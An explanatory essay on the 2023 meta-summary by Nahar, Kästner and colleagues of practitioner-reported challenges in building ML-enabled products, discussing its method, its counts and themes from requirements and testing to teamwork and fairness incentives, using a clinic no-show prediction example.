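# The 2023 Meta-Summary of Challenges in Building Products with Machine-Learning Components by Nahar, Kästner and Colleagues

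## How the study pooled fifty papers and what its counts mean

Machine learning (ML) is a way of making software that takes its behavior from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Many companies now put it inside ordinary products, and some software engineering researchers study the difficulties they run into. In *A Meta-Summary of Challenges in Building Products with ML Components* (2023), Nadia Nahar, Haoran Zhang, Grace Lewis, Shurui Zhou and Christian Kästner collected the difficulties reported in 50 earlier interview and survey studies and sorted them into 24 themes. The paper covers challenges met by practitioners, the people who build such products for a living, including data scientists, software engineers and managers. Zhou worked at the University of Toronto and the other four at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, Lewis at its Software Engineering Institute.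 The paper appeared at CAIN 2023, a conference on the engineering of AI systems.

Suppose a clinic buys scheduling software that predicts which patients will miss their appointments, so that receptionists can phone them the day before. The prediction comes from a model, a mathematical function whose settings a computer adjusted until its outputs fitted the clinic's past attendance records. The part of the software that relies on this model is the ML component. The ML product is the whole software package, including the calendar, login page, reminder messages and ML component. Because patients' habits change, the developers will probably also want a pipeline, an automated chain of steps that prepares new data and then trains, tests and deploys a new model.

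The calendar in this product can have a specification, a statement of what the software must do, so people can check whether its output is right. When a patient cancels, the slot must become free; if it stays blocked, the software has a bug. Nobody can write such a rule for the prediction. If the model gives a patient a 70% chance of staying away and the patient turns up, that doesn't break any rule. The developers can only ask how often the model is wrong over many patients, and whether that error rate is acceptable to the clinic.

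### Why the authors reviewed interviews and surveys

Nahar and colleagues trace much of the research on engineering ML products to a 2015 paper by Sculley and colleagues on technical debt, programmers' term for shortcuts that save work now but create more later. That paper described the problems of building and running the infrastructure around a model. Researchers then began asking practitioners directly. Of the 50 such papers in the review, five date from 2017 or 2018 and the other 45 from 2019 to 2022.

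A researcher who spends months with a single team learns a great deal about it but cannot tell whether other teams have the same troubles. Interviews across many companies cover more teams in less depth. The meta-summary pools existing interview and survey studies to get still more breadth, which no earlier review had done. Most earlier reviews collected proposed solutions, such as techniques for testing models or securing them against attack. The two closest in aim, by Lwakatare and colleagues (2020) and by Paleyes, Urma and Lawrence (2022), drew on accounts that a few dozen teams had written of their own projects. Nahar and colleagues also believed that research on challenges was approaching saturation, so it was a good time to summarize it.

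### From 341 search results to 50 papers

The authors drew search terms from 21 papers they knew well from previous work. Their query looked for abstracts that contained a term for machine learning (such as "deep learning" or "data science"), a term for software engineering or deployment, and one of the words "interview", "survey" or "questionnaire". They ran it over seven databases for the years 2010 to 2022 and got 341 papers. Springer's database didn't support searching within abstracts, so they retrieved 5,612 papers from it with a full-text search and filtered the abstracts with a script, which left six.

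The query recovered 18 of the 21 seed papers, or about 86%. It missed two because their abstracts presented the research as a case study and did not mention the interviews, and the third because it was on a preprint server outside the search. The 86% somewhat overstates how well the query finds relevant papers, because Nahar and colleagues built the query from those same 21 papers.

The authors screened the 341 candidates by title and abstract, which left 60, then read those in full and kept 39. They examined 26 more papers from the reference lists of those they had kept and accepted 11, including the three missing seeds. The paper's text gives 86 for the first cut, but its table of sources shows that this includes the 26 found later through reference lists. The final 50 papers are 30 interview studies, 11 surveys and nine studies that used both methods.

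The study included a paper only if it reported software engineering challenges for ML systems that its authors had learned about by asking practitioners. The paper also had to be in English and either refereed or posted as a preprint in the form of a publication. The study excluded blog posts, technical reports and talks, along with the large literature on using machine learning to help programmers, which has a similar name but is a different subject.

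The review excluded studies that looked only at the model, and this exclusion shaped the results more than any other. It would include a study of how data scientists hand a finished model for predicting missed appointments to the programmers of a calendar, but not a study of how they choose the model's algorithm. The authors applied the same test within the papers they accepted, skipping passages about algorithms, notebook coding or the tuning of a model's settings. Because they left modeling out on purpose, the catalogue is not evidence that modeling is the easy part of the job.

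They also excluded studies that had interviewed only non-technical people, such as end users or experts in the field where the product would be used. Some themes consist largely of complaints about customers and managers, and because of this exclusion the review mostly has the complainants' side.

The authors decided whether to include borderline papers by discussing them. Of the five they name as examples, they included four among the 50 and left out the fifth, a field study of people developing intelligent systems, because they judged it too focused on the model.

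### Sorting 520 excerpts

The authors copied 520 excerpts from the 50 papers, each describing a challenge. They took only challenges that came from interview or survey answers, and ignored those that a paper had drawn from other literature or from its authors' own experience. They put each excerpt on a virtual card on a shared online board. The team then sorted the cards into piles of similar challenges, a technique called card sorting, and kept moving cards, merging piles and splitting them until everyone was satisfied. They summed up each pile in a sentence, and these sentences are the 24 themes. (An overview table in the preprint lists only 23, because it omits the theme on documentation, which the text treats like the rest.) The team also grouped the themes under stages of development, such as requirements or quality assurance, and under matters that affect every stage, such as teamwork.

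Researchers who sort material like this often have two people do it separately and then report how far they agreed. Nahar and colleagues worked toward consensus instead, so there is no figure for how likely another team would be to draw the same borders between themes. Those borders determine the counts. For example, one theme covers unrealistic expectations among people who know little about machine learning, and another covers business goals too vague to turn into a target for a model. Each rests on 17 papers, and ten papers appear under both. A team that combined the two would have had a theme resting on 24 papers, comfortably the largest in the catalogue. I wouldn't quite call this a defect, since someone has to draw the lines somewhere, and the researchers published the whole board so that doubtful readers can redraw them.

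### Two effect sizes from nursing research

Margarete Sandelowski and Julie Barroso developed the study's method, the qualitative meta-summary, in nursing research. Sandelowski, Barroso and Voils (2007), in *Using qualitative metasummary to synthesize qualitative and quantitative descriptive findings*, describe its steps as extracting findings, grouping them, formatting them and calculating effect sizes. A meta-summary adds up existing findings, while most ways of combining interview studies aim at a new interpretation. For this reason, Barnett-Page and Thomas (2009) set it apart from the other methods they reviewed in *Methods for the synthesis of qualitative research*. Adding up findings suited Nahar and colleagues because they wanted some sense of which challenges come up most.

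The frequency effect size of a theme is the number of papers that report it divided by the number of papers in the review. For a theme that 17 papers report:

17 ÷ 50 = 0.34, or 34%

Each paper is therefore worth two percentage points. The 24 themes range from three papers (6%) to 19 (38%).

A paper's intensity effect size is the number of findings in that paper divided by the number in the whole review. Ummel, Achille and Mekkelholt (2011), in *Donors and Recipients of Living Kidney Donation*, calculated both intensity and frequency effect sizes in a review of 15 studies. Seven of the studies described the donor's decision as altruistic and natural, which gave that theme a frequency effect size of 46.7%. One study contained 18 of the review's 54 findings, so its intensity effect size was 33.3%.

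Nahar and colleagues report only frequency. They describe intensity differently from Ummel and colleagues, as the number of times a paper mentions a challenge, and say that papers do not report mentions consistently enough to count. That is a fair reason to leave out a count of mentions, but a reader can still calculate Ummel and colleagues' version from the citations under the 24 theme headings.

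Those headings together cite 50 different papers, so every paper the authors selected contributed to at least one theme. The contributions are very uneven. The authors' own 2022 interview study, *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems*, appears under 12 of the 24 themes, an intensity of 50%. Only a 2018 study of deep learning projects by Arpteg and colleagues appears under as many. Brennen's 2020 study of what people want from explainable AI appears under one. A broad study will touch many themes, and nothing here suggests that the authors favored their own work. But they had already sorted similar material for the 2022 study, and those earlier categories probably had some influence on the later ones.

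The counts are also slightly imprecise. The theme on organizational incentives has eight papers in its heading, but the paragraph below it cites a ninth for the same problem, a study of fairness by Holstein and colleagues (2019). Counting that paper would raise the theme's share from 16% to 18%. Differences of one or two papers between themes are too small to support conclusions.

### What the 4,758 practitioners do and do not add

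The paper's subtitle refers to "4758+ Practitioners". This is the sum of 947 interviews and 3,811 survey responses from the 43 papers that gave figures. The plus sign is there because the other seven papers gave none. The authors acknowledge that some people may have taken part in more than one study, so the number of separate individuals could be lower than the total.

The 34% is a share of the 50 papers, and a paper counts once whether a single interviewee raised the problem or nearly every respondent did. It therefore does not mean that 34% of the 4,758 practitioners, or some 1,600 people, reported the problem.

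The theme on unrealistic expectations includes a survey of 793 data scientists at Microsoft (Kim and colleagues, 2018) and an interview study with four data scientists (Vogelsang and Borg, 2019). Each adds two percentage points to the share of papers reporting the theme. These are extreme cases, but the totals show the same imbalance. The 20 studies with a survey collected about 190 responses each on average, and the 39 with interviews about 24 each, before allowing for the papers that gave no figures. Equal weight is normal in this method, and four long interviews may well explain a problem better than several hundred survey responses, but they cannot show how common the problem is in the industry.

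Overlap between studies can distort the percentage too. *Sexual learning among East African adolescents*, a review that uses the same method, gives Sandelowski and Barroso's formula with a correction that excludes reports with duplicate or overlapping samples from the count. Nahar and colleagues divide by 50 throughout and mention no such correction. Alex Serban is first author on three of their 50 papers, and Jan Bosch co-wrote four. Shared authors do not prove shared respondents, but these are the papers where one would look for them.

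Sandelowski and Barroso hold that the numbers mean nothing alone and are useful only for comparing findings within a review, according to *Honoring the voices of bereaved caregivers*, another health study that uses their method. Even that comparison depends on what researchers chose to ask about. Ellis, Chebsey and colleagues (2016), in *Systematic review to understand and improve care after stillbirth*, warn that researchers' interests may make some findings more frequent. The documentation theme looks like an example. Nine papers report it, four of them appear under no other theme, and three of those four have "documentation" in their titles. Nahar and colleagues acknowledge that some of their papers specialize in this way and ask readers to be careful about treating frequently reported challenges as more common.

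### What the pooling could not recover

Nahar's team worked from published papers and had no access to transcripts or raw survey answers. Suppose a developer of the clinic's software tells an interviewer that the clinic expects the predictions never to be wrong. The interviewer writes a sentence about it, and Nahar's team copies the sentence onto a card and sorts it into a pile. If the interviewer did not record how much harm the expectation did, or whether the developer found a way around it, the team cannot recover that information from the card. The percentages don't measure harm either, since a nuisance that 17 papers report gets a higher percentage than a disaster that three report.

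The authors wanted to compare roles and industries, for example to see whether managers and data scientists report different problems. They also wanted to know whether surveys and interviews bring out different challenges, and whether open and closed questions do. They say the original papers do not report the necessary information consistently or in enough detail for these comparisons.

Nahar, Kästner and colleagues warn most firmly against assuming that a challenge was absent because a paper didn't mention it. The papers mostly reported challenges and seldom said that one was absent or unimportant, and 31 of the 50 explicitly aimed to identify challenges. If 17 papers report unrealistic expectations, that doesn't mean the other 33 found expectations to be realistic, since many of the researchers may never have asked. For the same reason, Nahar and colleagues gave up looking for conflicts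 between studies, which a meta-summary can in principle reveal. The 34% is the share of these papers that reported the problem, and the true share of teams that face it could be much higher or lower.

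## The problems reported in requirements, design, data and testing

Seventeen of the 24 themes concern the technical work of building an ML product. The table lists them with the number of papers that report each.

| Stage | Problem | Papers (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | People who know little about machine learning expect too much of it | 17 |
| | Business goals are too vague to turn into measures of a model's performance | 17 |
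| | Laws on data and machine learning restrict development | 7 |
| Architecture | Teams struggle to move from a model to a pipeline and a whole system | 11 |
| | Entanglement and hidden dependencies complicate the design | 11 |
| | Training and deployment are hard to scale on varied hardware | 10 |
| | Teams think about monitoring and change mostly after launch | 15 |
| Model development | Tools and technical support fall short | 19 |
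| | Colleagues disagree about code quality | 3 |
| Data | Data quality is hard to check and improve | 17 |
| | Company security and privacy rules limit access to data | 10 |
| | Teams lack support for detecting training-serving skew | 7 |
| | Teams cannot keep track of versions and origins of data | 7 |
| Testing | Models have no specification to test against | 19 |
| | Testing of pipelines, interacting models and whole systems is hard and often neglected | 8 |
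| | Testing and monitoring in production are hard and often not done | 5 |
| | There is no standard way to assess fairness, security and safety | 9 |

### The missing specification

Unrealistic customer expectations are an old problem in software, and practitioners in 17 papers blame the machine-learning version on low AI literacy, meaning too little understanding of what machine learning can do, what it costs and how it fails. Nahar and colleagues report that some customers demand a model with no false positives. For the clinic, that would mean never phoning a patient who was going to turn up anyway. Other customers will pay for the coding but not for the experiments before it or the improvements after launch, because they think of a model as something a developer finishes. Data scientists have similar trouble with their own managers and designers.

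Practitioners still make this complaint. In *Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems*, Abdelkader, Abdelrazek and colleagues (2025) asked 30 software engineers, data scientists and other professionals to choose, from a list of 12, their five main difficulties in integrating models. Half of them chose unrealistic expectations. The researchers recruited through their own contacts and online forums, and only 33 of the 85 people who agreed to take part finished the questionnaire, so the figures are a rough guide at best.

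Even a well-informed clinic would have trouble specifying what it wanted. If its managers wanted fewer empty appointment slots, the developers would have to turn that goal into something they could measure. Accuracy is a poor measure, though an obvious one. If 100 of every 1,000 patients miss their appointments, a model that predicts that everyone will come is 90% accurate but doesn't help the clinic reduce empty slots.

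An example with invented figures compares two models that do flag patients. Model A flags 100 patients, of whom 60 would have missed their appointments. It wrongly flags 40 people and overlooks another 40, so it is right about 920 of 1,000 patients, or 92%. Model B flags 250 and catches 85 of the 100 absentees. It wrongly flags 165 people and overlooks 15, so it is right about only 82%. If a phone call always saves the slot, model B requires 150 more calls than model A and saves 25 more slots. The less accurate model is therefore the better choice whenever an empty slot costs the clinic more than six phone calls. Only the clinic's managers can say whether it does, and they have probably never had a reason to work it out.

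The same gap causes problems in testing. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) defines an ML bug as an imperfection that causes a mismatch between existing and required conditions. For the clinic's predictions, the required condition is an agreed error rate, such as overlooking no more than 20 of every 100 absentees. If nobody agreed on a rate at the start, the tester can measure that model B overlooks 15 but can't tell whether it has passed. The tester also doesn't know which mistakes matter most (a missed dialysis session is worse than a missed check-up) or when the model is good enough to stop testing.

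Ten of the 17 papers that report vague goals are also among the 19 that report testing without a specification. This overlap fits the idea that both themes describe the same problem at different stages, although broad studies would tend to appear under both anyway.

Better discipline at the start of a project would help teams set an acceptable error rate, but it would not produce a full specification. Sculley, Holt and colleagues point out in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* that developers need machine learning exactly when they cannot express the desired behavior as program logic.

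Practitioners also struggle to collect test data that resembles the data the product will receive in use, and to get correct answers to compare with the model's output. A model that gives a wrong answer usually doesn't crash or show an error message. When Abdelkader and colleagues asked about problems in running products, 19 of the 30 respondents put this silent failure in their top five, making it the most common choice. Nineteen said they learn from user feedback that a model is going wrong, and 16 said they use monitoring tools. At the clinic, the first sign might be a receptionist mentioning that the calls no longer seem to help much.

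Practitioners in seven papers find regulatory requirements hard to meet. Under privacy laws such as the European GDPR, they need people's consent to use their data and must be able to remove a person's data from the training set if that person withdraws consent. In some regulated fields, developers must be able to explain each decision a model makes, so they cannot use deep learning.

### Why changing one input can change everything

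Programmers keep large software manageable by dividing it into parts with fixed boundaries. Someone can rewrite the clinic's login page without looking at the calendar, provided the new page hands over the same information as the old one. Sculley and colleagues, who worked at Google, argue that models erode these boundaries, and practitioners in 11 papers describe the results. The effect shows up even in a very simple model, one that computes a patient's risk score as a weighted sum:

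score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is an input, such as the patient's age, distance from the clinic or number of missed appointments, and each w is the weight on that input. Training sets all the weights together to fit the whole sum to past records, so no weight has a correct value by itself. For example, distance and travel time carry much the same information, so training may split their effect on the prediction between their two weights. If a developer removes travel time and retrains the model, the weight on distance has to account for that effect alone, and the weights on other inputs related to distance also change.

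Suppose the clinic begins to count late cancellations as missed appointments. The model has not changed, but one of its inputs rises for many patients, and so do their scores. The reminder component puts everyone above a fixed score on the call list, so the list gets longer. The developers can retrain the model, but the new one will have different weights throughout and make different mistakes. Another programmer may also have been using the score, without telling anyone, to decide which slots to double-book. Sculley and colleagues call this an undeclared consumer, and the developers may not learn of it until two patients arrive for the same slot.

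If an input has always been slightly wrong, the model has been fitted to the error, so correcting the input can make its predictions worse. Sculley and colleagues sum this up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything" and extend it to training settings and data selection. "Everything" is a little strong, since many changes have almost no effect, but developers can't tell which ones without running the model again and measuring.

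Shome, Cruz and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners in Europe for *It Comes in Notebooks*. One described a case in which someone changed a database query that fed a model. The pipeline kept running, but the model's output slowly got worse, and business decisions were based on it. The interviewee estimated the potential damage at close to millions of euros. The team had deliberately not shared development decisions with the operations staff, to save time on coordination. It added automatic alerts afterwards.

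### From a notebook to a running system

Practitioners in 11 papers struggle to move from building a model to building the pipeline and product around it. Data scientists usually develop a model in a computational notebook, a document that shows the result of each piece of code beneath it. Complaints about the quality of this code are common, though only three papers report conflicts over it. Shome and colleagues asked their interviewees what they change when they move a notebook prototype into production. The researchers identified 23 kinds of change, related them to 20 software qualities such as reliability, and found seven trade-offs.

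Shome and colleagues mainly argue that tidying the code is only part of the job. A data scientist working in a notebook looks at each result before running the next piece, and would notice a column of ages full of zeros. Nobody watches a pipeline that retrains the clinic's model at night, so a programmer must write a check that stops the run if it finds impossible ages. They call this postponed work "oversight debt" and consider it unavoidable, even when the notebook is clean.

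A careful data scientist could write the age check in the notebook on the first day, so that claim seems slightly too strong. One interviewee wrote well-structured code from the start and had an easier time later. But teams abandon many prototypes, which wastes the early effort, so postponing this work is often sensible. Either way, a manager who budgets only for cleaning up the code will budget too little.

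The interviews also illustrate the scaling problems that ten papers report. Prototypes often run on a small sample stored on one computer. One interviewee said that with the full data, even averaging a single column can take a very long time. Developers therefore rewrite the code for a system that spreads the work over many machines. Code that worked on a laptop may then fail because those machines run a different version of the programming language. Practitioners in the meta-summary mention the same mismatch, and some feel overwhelmed by the number of tools available.

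Lack of tools and support is one of the two most widely reported problems, appearing in 19 papers. The complaints are mostly about existing tools, which practitioners say are unavailable where they work, need too much expert knowledge or handle only certain kinds of data. Many teams also can't spare the engineers to build their own.

### Data that changes and data out of reach

Seventeen papers report trouble with data quality. Cleaning and assembling data takes a lot of time, and the people doing it often lack information that others have. A data scientist can see that a patient's record lists three appointments on one morning, but may need a receptionist to explain whether that is a mistake or a series of tests. Ten papers report that company rules on security and privacy keep developers from the data they need, or from copying it to their own machines to find a fault. One of Shome and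 colleagues' interviewees was not allowed to store any client information. This restriction protects the clients, but it also prevents the team from checking past predictions, so the team relies on what users report.

Training-serving skew, a mismatch between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use, appears in seven papers. At the clinic, even a new bus route could cause it, because distance would no longer predict absence as it used to.

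The product can also distort its own future training data. When a receptionist phones a high-risk patient and the patient comes, the record shows an attended appointment, and a model retrained on such records rates similar patients as low-risk. Sculley and colleagues call this a feedback loop. One of Shome and colleagues' interviewees avoids it by retraining only on internet traffic that no model has handled. The clinic could do the same by leaving a few randomly chosen patients off the call list, though this would leave some slots empty.

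Seven papers also report that it is hard to record which version of the data produced which model. Without that record, developers cannot tell whether a drop in accuracy comes from the data or the code.

In Abdelkader and colleagues' survey, 17 of the 30 respondents put training-serving skew among their top five problems in production, and 19 put keeping track of model versions among their top five in integration. Neither problem looks rare among these respondents, although they chose from a list and might not have brought up these problems themselves. Tracking models is also not quite the same as tracking data.

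### Monitoring as an afterthought

Models need monitoring after launch because data changes. Practitioners in 15 papers agree that this matters, but report that teams seldom plan for it and often improvise with manual checks. Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, surveyed 91 practitioners in 11 countries, more than a third of them in Pakistan. Of all respondents, 77% said they monitor their systems in production: 47% mainly with automated tools, 19% by hand, 9% through user feedback and 2% with a mixture.

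That sounds better than the meta-summary would suggest. However, Naveed and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 188 practitioners by Zimelewicz and colleagues, which found that most models in production go unmonitored. Both findings can be true, since a person who monitors only one model out of five still counts as someone who monitors.

Seventy percent of the 91 people had seen problems in a running system, most often a decline in the quality of the model's output. About three quarters of those who monitor their systems had seen such problems, compared with fewer than half of those who don't. This is probably because developers don't see the faults in unmonitored systems, or because teams start monitoring after something has gone wrong, rather than because unmonitored systems are healthier. However, the group without monitoring has only about 20 people.

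About 40% of respondents need three days or more to find and fix a problem. Only 34% (some 31 people) answered the question about what makes monitoring hard. They complained mainly about complicated setup and extra work, including false alarms. Several said they monitor generative AI by hand because they lack suitable tools. Teams do have other monitoring tools, so the difficulty seems to have shifted from the lack of tools that Nahar and colleagues found in older studies to getting the tools to work.

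### The low counts for testing the whole system

A product can fail even when its model is correct. For example, the clinic's model may correctly flag a patient whose record has no phone number, but the reminder component may then crash and leave everyone after that patient off the call list. Practitioners in eight papers report that testing pipelines and whole systems is difficult and often neglected.

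Five papers report trouble with testing in production, which means testing on real users. Developers often use an A/B test, which gives two groups of users different versions and compares the results. These tests take a long time, and a change in an outcome such as attendance may be due more to the weather than to the model. Nine papers report the lack of any standard way to assess fairness, security and safety. Some teams wait for customers to complain about unfairness, and some assume that the algorithms are inherently secure.

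These counts surprised Nahar and colleagues, who had expected more concern about quality beyond the model. The team suggests that practitioners may not find such testing hard, or that most organizations, especially outside the big technology companies, are not yet mature enough to think about it. Another possible explanation, given the limits of the team's method, is that many of the original researchers never asked practitioners about it.

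Some of the surprise also comes from how Nahar and colleagues sorted the problems into themes. The themes on whole-system testing, testing in production, and fairness, security and safety together cite 19 different papers, the same number as the theme on testing models. Combining the first group of themes into one would have removed the contrast.

A later survey suggests that practitioners don't find this testing easy. For *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components*, Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues (2026) asked 22 people to rate how hard it is to test 30 qualities of an ML component, such as resilience and privacy. Most ratings fell between moderately difficult and difficult. Grace Lewis also co-wrote the meta-summary. The survey is only indirect evidence, because her team had removed every quality that developers can test only in the complete system.

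More evidence points to immaturity. When Lewis and colleagues asked which properties people test or should test, accuracy made up about 19% of the 128 answers, and no other property came near it. Over half of the respondents had at most read about quality attributes, as software engineers call such properties. A participant in *Continuous Integration Practices in Machine Learning Projects* (2025), a study of automated building and testing, said that under the pressure to deploy models "test coverage is simply not a priority". *A Large-Scale Study of Model Integration in ML-Enabled Software Systems* (2024) found that only 33% of the open-source systems examined contain any unit tests, which check small pieces of code individually. But most of those systems are libraries and frameworks, and companies may test the products they sell more thoroughly.

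The evidence is mixed on whether researchers failed to ask about testing. Abdelkader and colleagues listed "how to test ML model components in software systems" as an option, and only nine of 30 people chose it. Each person had five choices, so some may have found testing hard and still picked other options. Shome and colleagues asked what people change on the way to production, and eight of the 13 described building tests or validation checks. How often testing comes up evidently depends a good deal on the question. Ease is the least convincing of the three explanations, but to separate immaturity from unasked questions, a study would have to ask the same teams whether they test the whole system and, if they don't, why not.

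## The problems reported in planning, documentation and teams

The other seven themes concern how people plan, document and divide the work. One covers system-level qualities, which are properties of the whole product such as safety, security, privacy and fairness.

| Area | Problem | Papers (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Teams work ad hoc, without a well-defined process | 11 |
| | Effort and time are hard to estimate | 7 |
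| | Documentation matters more than in other software and is harder to write | 9 |
| Organization and teams | Teams lack some of the skills they need | 12 |
| | Teams are badly prepared for work across disciplines | 11 |
| | Development is expensive and budgets are limited | 6 |
| | Organizations offer too few incentives, resources and education for system-level qualities | 8 |

### Work that does not fit a two-week plan

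Many software teams work in sprints, fixed periods of about two weeks. At the start of a sprint, the team picks tasks it expects to finish, and at the end it shows the results. Suppose the clinic wants a button that lets receptionists reschedule an appointment. A programmer who has built similar buttons can estimate how many days this one will take, and is unlikely to discover halfway through that it is impossible.

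Suppose the clinic wants a model that catches 80 of every 100 absentees without flagging more than 150 patients in 1,000. Whether any model can do that depends on how well the clinic's records predict who will stay away. If most absences come from sick children and broken-down cars, no algorithm will reach the target, because nobody records those things in advance. The developers can only find out by trying different inputs and algorithms and measuring the results. A failed attempt doesn't settle the question, since the next one might succeed. After two weeks, they may have only a list of things that didn't work.

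Practitioners in 11 papers struggle to find a good process for building products with machine-learning components. Some had tried agile methods, a flexible way of managing work in sprints, but found the sprints too short and too rigid for an initial feasibility study. Seven papers, including six of those 11, report trouble estimating effort.

The count of seven is slightly too low because it leaves out Nahar and colleagues' own 2022 interview study, in which 19 of 45 participants said that uncertainty about the ML component made timelines hard to estimate.

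Three of those participants said their teams had deployed poor models because they ran out of time. Others add spare time to the schedule or set aside a fixed period for research at the start. A fixed research period limits what the clinic spends on finding out whether a good model is feasible, although it doesn't show how long building one will take.

In *Agile Management for Machine Learning* (2025), Romao, Villamizar and colleagues reviewed 27 papers and found that effort estimation was the main challenge. Some of the papers propose letting a work cycle run until a piece of work is finished, while still holding meetings at regular intervals. Others propose Kanban, a method without sprints in which a team limits how many tasks it has in progress. Another proposal is to give the programmers a simple working model early. At the clinic, this could be a model that flags everyone who missed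 their last appointment, so that programmers can build the call list while the data scientists keep experimenting. Only 17 of the 27 papers include any empirical evaluation, and just one is an experiment, so managers have little evidence about which of these alternatives to the sprint works best.

Uncertainty also makes the cost harder to justify. Practitioners in six papers report tight budgets for hardware, cloud storage and the specialized chips that train models. Small companies in particular struggle to show that the expected return justifies the expense. To estimate its return, the clinic's supplier, for example, would need to know how many empty slots the model will prevent, which it can't know until it has spent much of the money.

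### What a finished model leaves out

Suppose the clinic closed for repairs one spring and its software recorded every patient as absent. The developers remove those months before training the model. The finished model contains only weights, which do not show the removal. The pipeline code may include a line that drops those months, but not the reason. Two years later, a new developer who wants more data deletes that line, and the predictions get worse. Abandoned experiments often leave even less of a record, so the new developer may also spend weeks repeating one that a predecessor already tried.

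Practitioners in nine papers report problems with documentation, and some consider it more important for ML components than for other software because of the hidden decisions behind those components. When nobody writes the decisions down, a later team has trouble revising the model, repeating the analysis or fitting the model into a product. Two participants from one organization in the 2022 study said they had lost knowledge, and even the model, through staff turnover.

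The data needs explaining too. Another participant in that study could not keep track of all the features, or input values, in a shared database. Other teams kept adding more, so a single row could have 10,000.

Practitioners struggle to describe a model to readers with different backgrounds and to decide how much detail to include. They mostly blame vague guidelines and a lack of resources and incentives. Writers have little incentive because explaining a model takes their time now and benefits somebody else later.

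Formal documentation requirements don't entirely solve this. For *Exploring Collaboration and Communication Challenges in ML Engineering Teams* (2026), Azamnouri, Haug and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners at a global semiconductor company that required documents at project milestones. Employees also used slides, wiki pages and records of design decisions, but practice varied between projects. Some people kept private notes, and a few thought their systems needed hardly any documentation.

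### Where data scientists and software engineers clash

An ML product needs people who understand statistics, programming, operations, design and the field where customers will use it. Twelve papers report that teams lack some of these skills, and eleven report that specialists work together badly. Six papers report both problems.

The 2022 study examines these clashes in the most detail. Nahar and colleagues interviewed 45 practitioners from 28 organizations for 30 to 60 minutes each, deliberately recruiting most of them outside the big technology companies. They compared the answers with earlier research and sent a draft to the participants. The ten who replied all broadly agreed with it. Twenty-three participants worked mainly on machine learning and only nine on software engineering. Five were managers and none were clients, so the study probably represents the data scientists' side of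 these clashes better than the other sides.

The disagreements over requirements depended partly on what an organization built first. Thirteen organizations started with the model and designed a product around it. Their data scientists often received data and something to predict, but little explanation of what the prediction was for. One such team's customers liked the results but not the product's look and feel. Another 13 organizations started with the product, and some made promises before consulting their data scientists. One project manager wanted to claim that a model would have no false positives. The remaining two organizations developed both in parallel and reported fewer problems, but two cases are too few to recommend the approach with much confidence.

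Teams disagreed most often about training data. The team that builds a model usually doesn't collect the data and often has little power to demand more. One participant received a spreadsheet with 50 rows. Others got a single batch from colleagues who did not realize the model would need new data later. Teams that could hire their own data collectors were happier, although one participant found that labeling companies disagreed widely when the instructions were unclear.

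Integrating the model into the product caused trouble whoever was responsible for it. In 18 organizations, the model's developers also had to deploy and run it, and some data scientists wanted engineers to take over that work. Where engineers handled deployment, some received badly packaged code and knew too little about the model to fix it. Ordinary words also caused confusion, since "performance" may mean accuracy to a data scientist but response time to many engineers.

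Seventeen of the study's 45 participants mentioned poor code quality, but the meta-summary's theme on code-quality conflicts includes only three papers, including this study.

The interviews suggest another reason why testing of whole products gets neglected. Data scientists often thought their job ended once they had delivered an accurate model, and several product teams had no plan for testing the model and the rest of the software together. This testing could therefore be missed even when both groups did their own jobs properly.

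### From complaints to causes

The 2022 study had few managers, but *Socio-Technical Anti-Patterns in Building ML-Enabled Software* (2023) drew mainly on people in charge. Alina Mailach and Norbert Siegmund analyzed 73 videos (66 hours) of talks and conversations published by an online community for people who put models into production. They identified 17 anti-patterns, or recurring ways projects go wrong, and linked them to causes and to the speakers' recommendations.

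One anti-pattern is the long release cycle. After a data scientist hands over a model, an engineer may have to rewrite it in another programming language and check that the new version behaves like the old one. When the data scientist improves the model, the process starts again. Mailach and Siegmund attribute this to the two professions' different tools and working cultures, and to their ignorance of each other's work. Some speakers recommend a model registry, which stores each model with its code, data and settings. The researchers think such tools ease the symptoms without removing the causes. Speakers suggest addressing the causes by putting both professions in one team or having a data scientist and an engineer work on the code together.

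Another anti-pattern is hiring data scientists for engineering work. One speaker described a company that needed people to build and maintain pipelines but kept looking for data scientists because "It has data in the title". Many of its existing staff were statisticians without the necessary engineering experience. The researchers blame vague job titles, poorly informed managers and a shortage of skilled applicants. Speakers advise managers to work out which skills the task requires before choosing a title. If it's unclear how much data science a project will need, some speakers would hire an engineer who can learn data science.

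Mailach and Siegmund's findings match many of those from the 2022 study, which lends both some support because the two studies used such different material. However, Mailach and Siegmund first selected videos by searching the transcripts for the word "team", which made team problems likely to dominate. The recommendations come from speakers' experience, not from trials. About 15% of the companies represented were in the ML platform business, and those companies may have had a commercial reason to favor tools.

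Mailach and Siegmund leave open whether these anti-patterns are specific to machine learning or occur in software work generally. At least one is general, since researchers had already described software professionals choosing technologies because they would look good on a résumé. Hiring the wrong people is hardly unique to machine learning either. Uncertainty about what accuracy is reachable is more likely to be specific to machine learning, because it comes from the data and remains even in a well-managed team, though other research-heavy projects probably face something similar.

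In their semiconductor study, Azamnouri and colleagues found 16 challenges, the most critical being unclear roles and responsibilities. They consider many of the familiar problems fundamental to ML products, and think that hardware and strict data rules make some of them worse. But the company had no central ML team and assigned people to projects as needed, which could blur responsibilities in any project, so the study doesn't settle whether these problems are specific to ML. None of these studies compared ML teams with teams building ordinary software. Doing so within one company would be a better test.

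### Fairness, safety and security without a reward

Eight papers report that weak incentives, scarce resources and poor education keep teams from achieving system-level qualities. Practitioners mention fairness most often. Teams also neglect safety, security and privacy, either because they don't know about the risks or to save development costs. In the 2022 study, only two of the 45 participants had received any fairness requirements, and nine said fairness was not a concern for them yet.

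Rakova et al. (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, explain how this happens inside companies. They interviewed 26 people in 19 organizations whose work involved fairness or other social effects of AI. Eleven did this work voluntarily, outside their official jobs. Employers most commonly judged the interviewees on whether their work produced revenue, and performance reviews often gave no credit for preventing harm. An employee who spends a month preventing harm may therefore look less productive than a colleague who spends it on a new feature.

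Most of the organizations acted only under outside pressure, such as bad press or the law. Some employees used this pressure by asking in meetings, "What if ProPublica found out about ...?", naming the American investigative news organization. Several companies set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models about to go into use.

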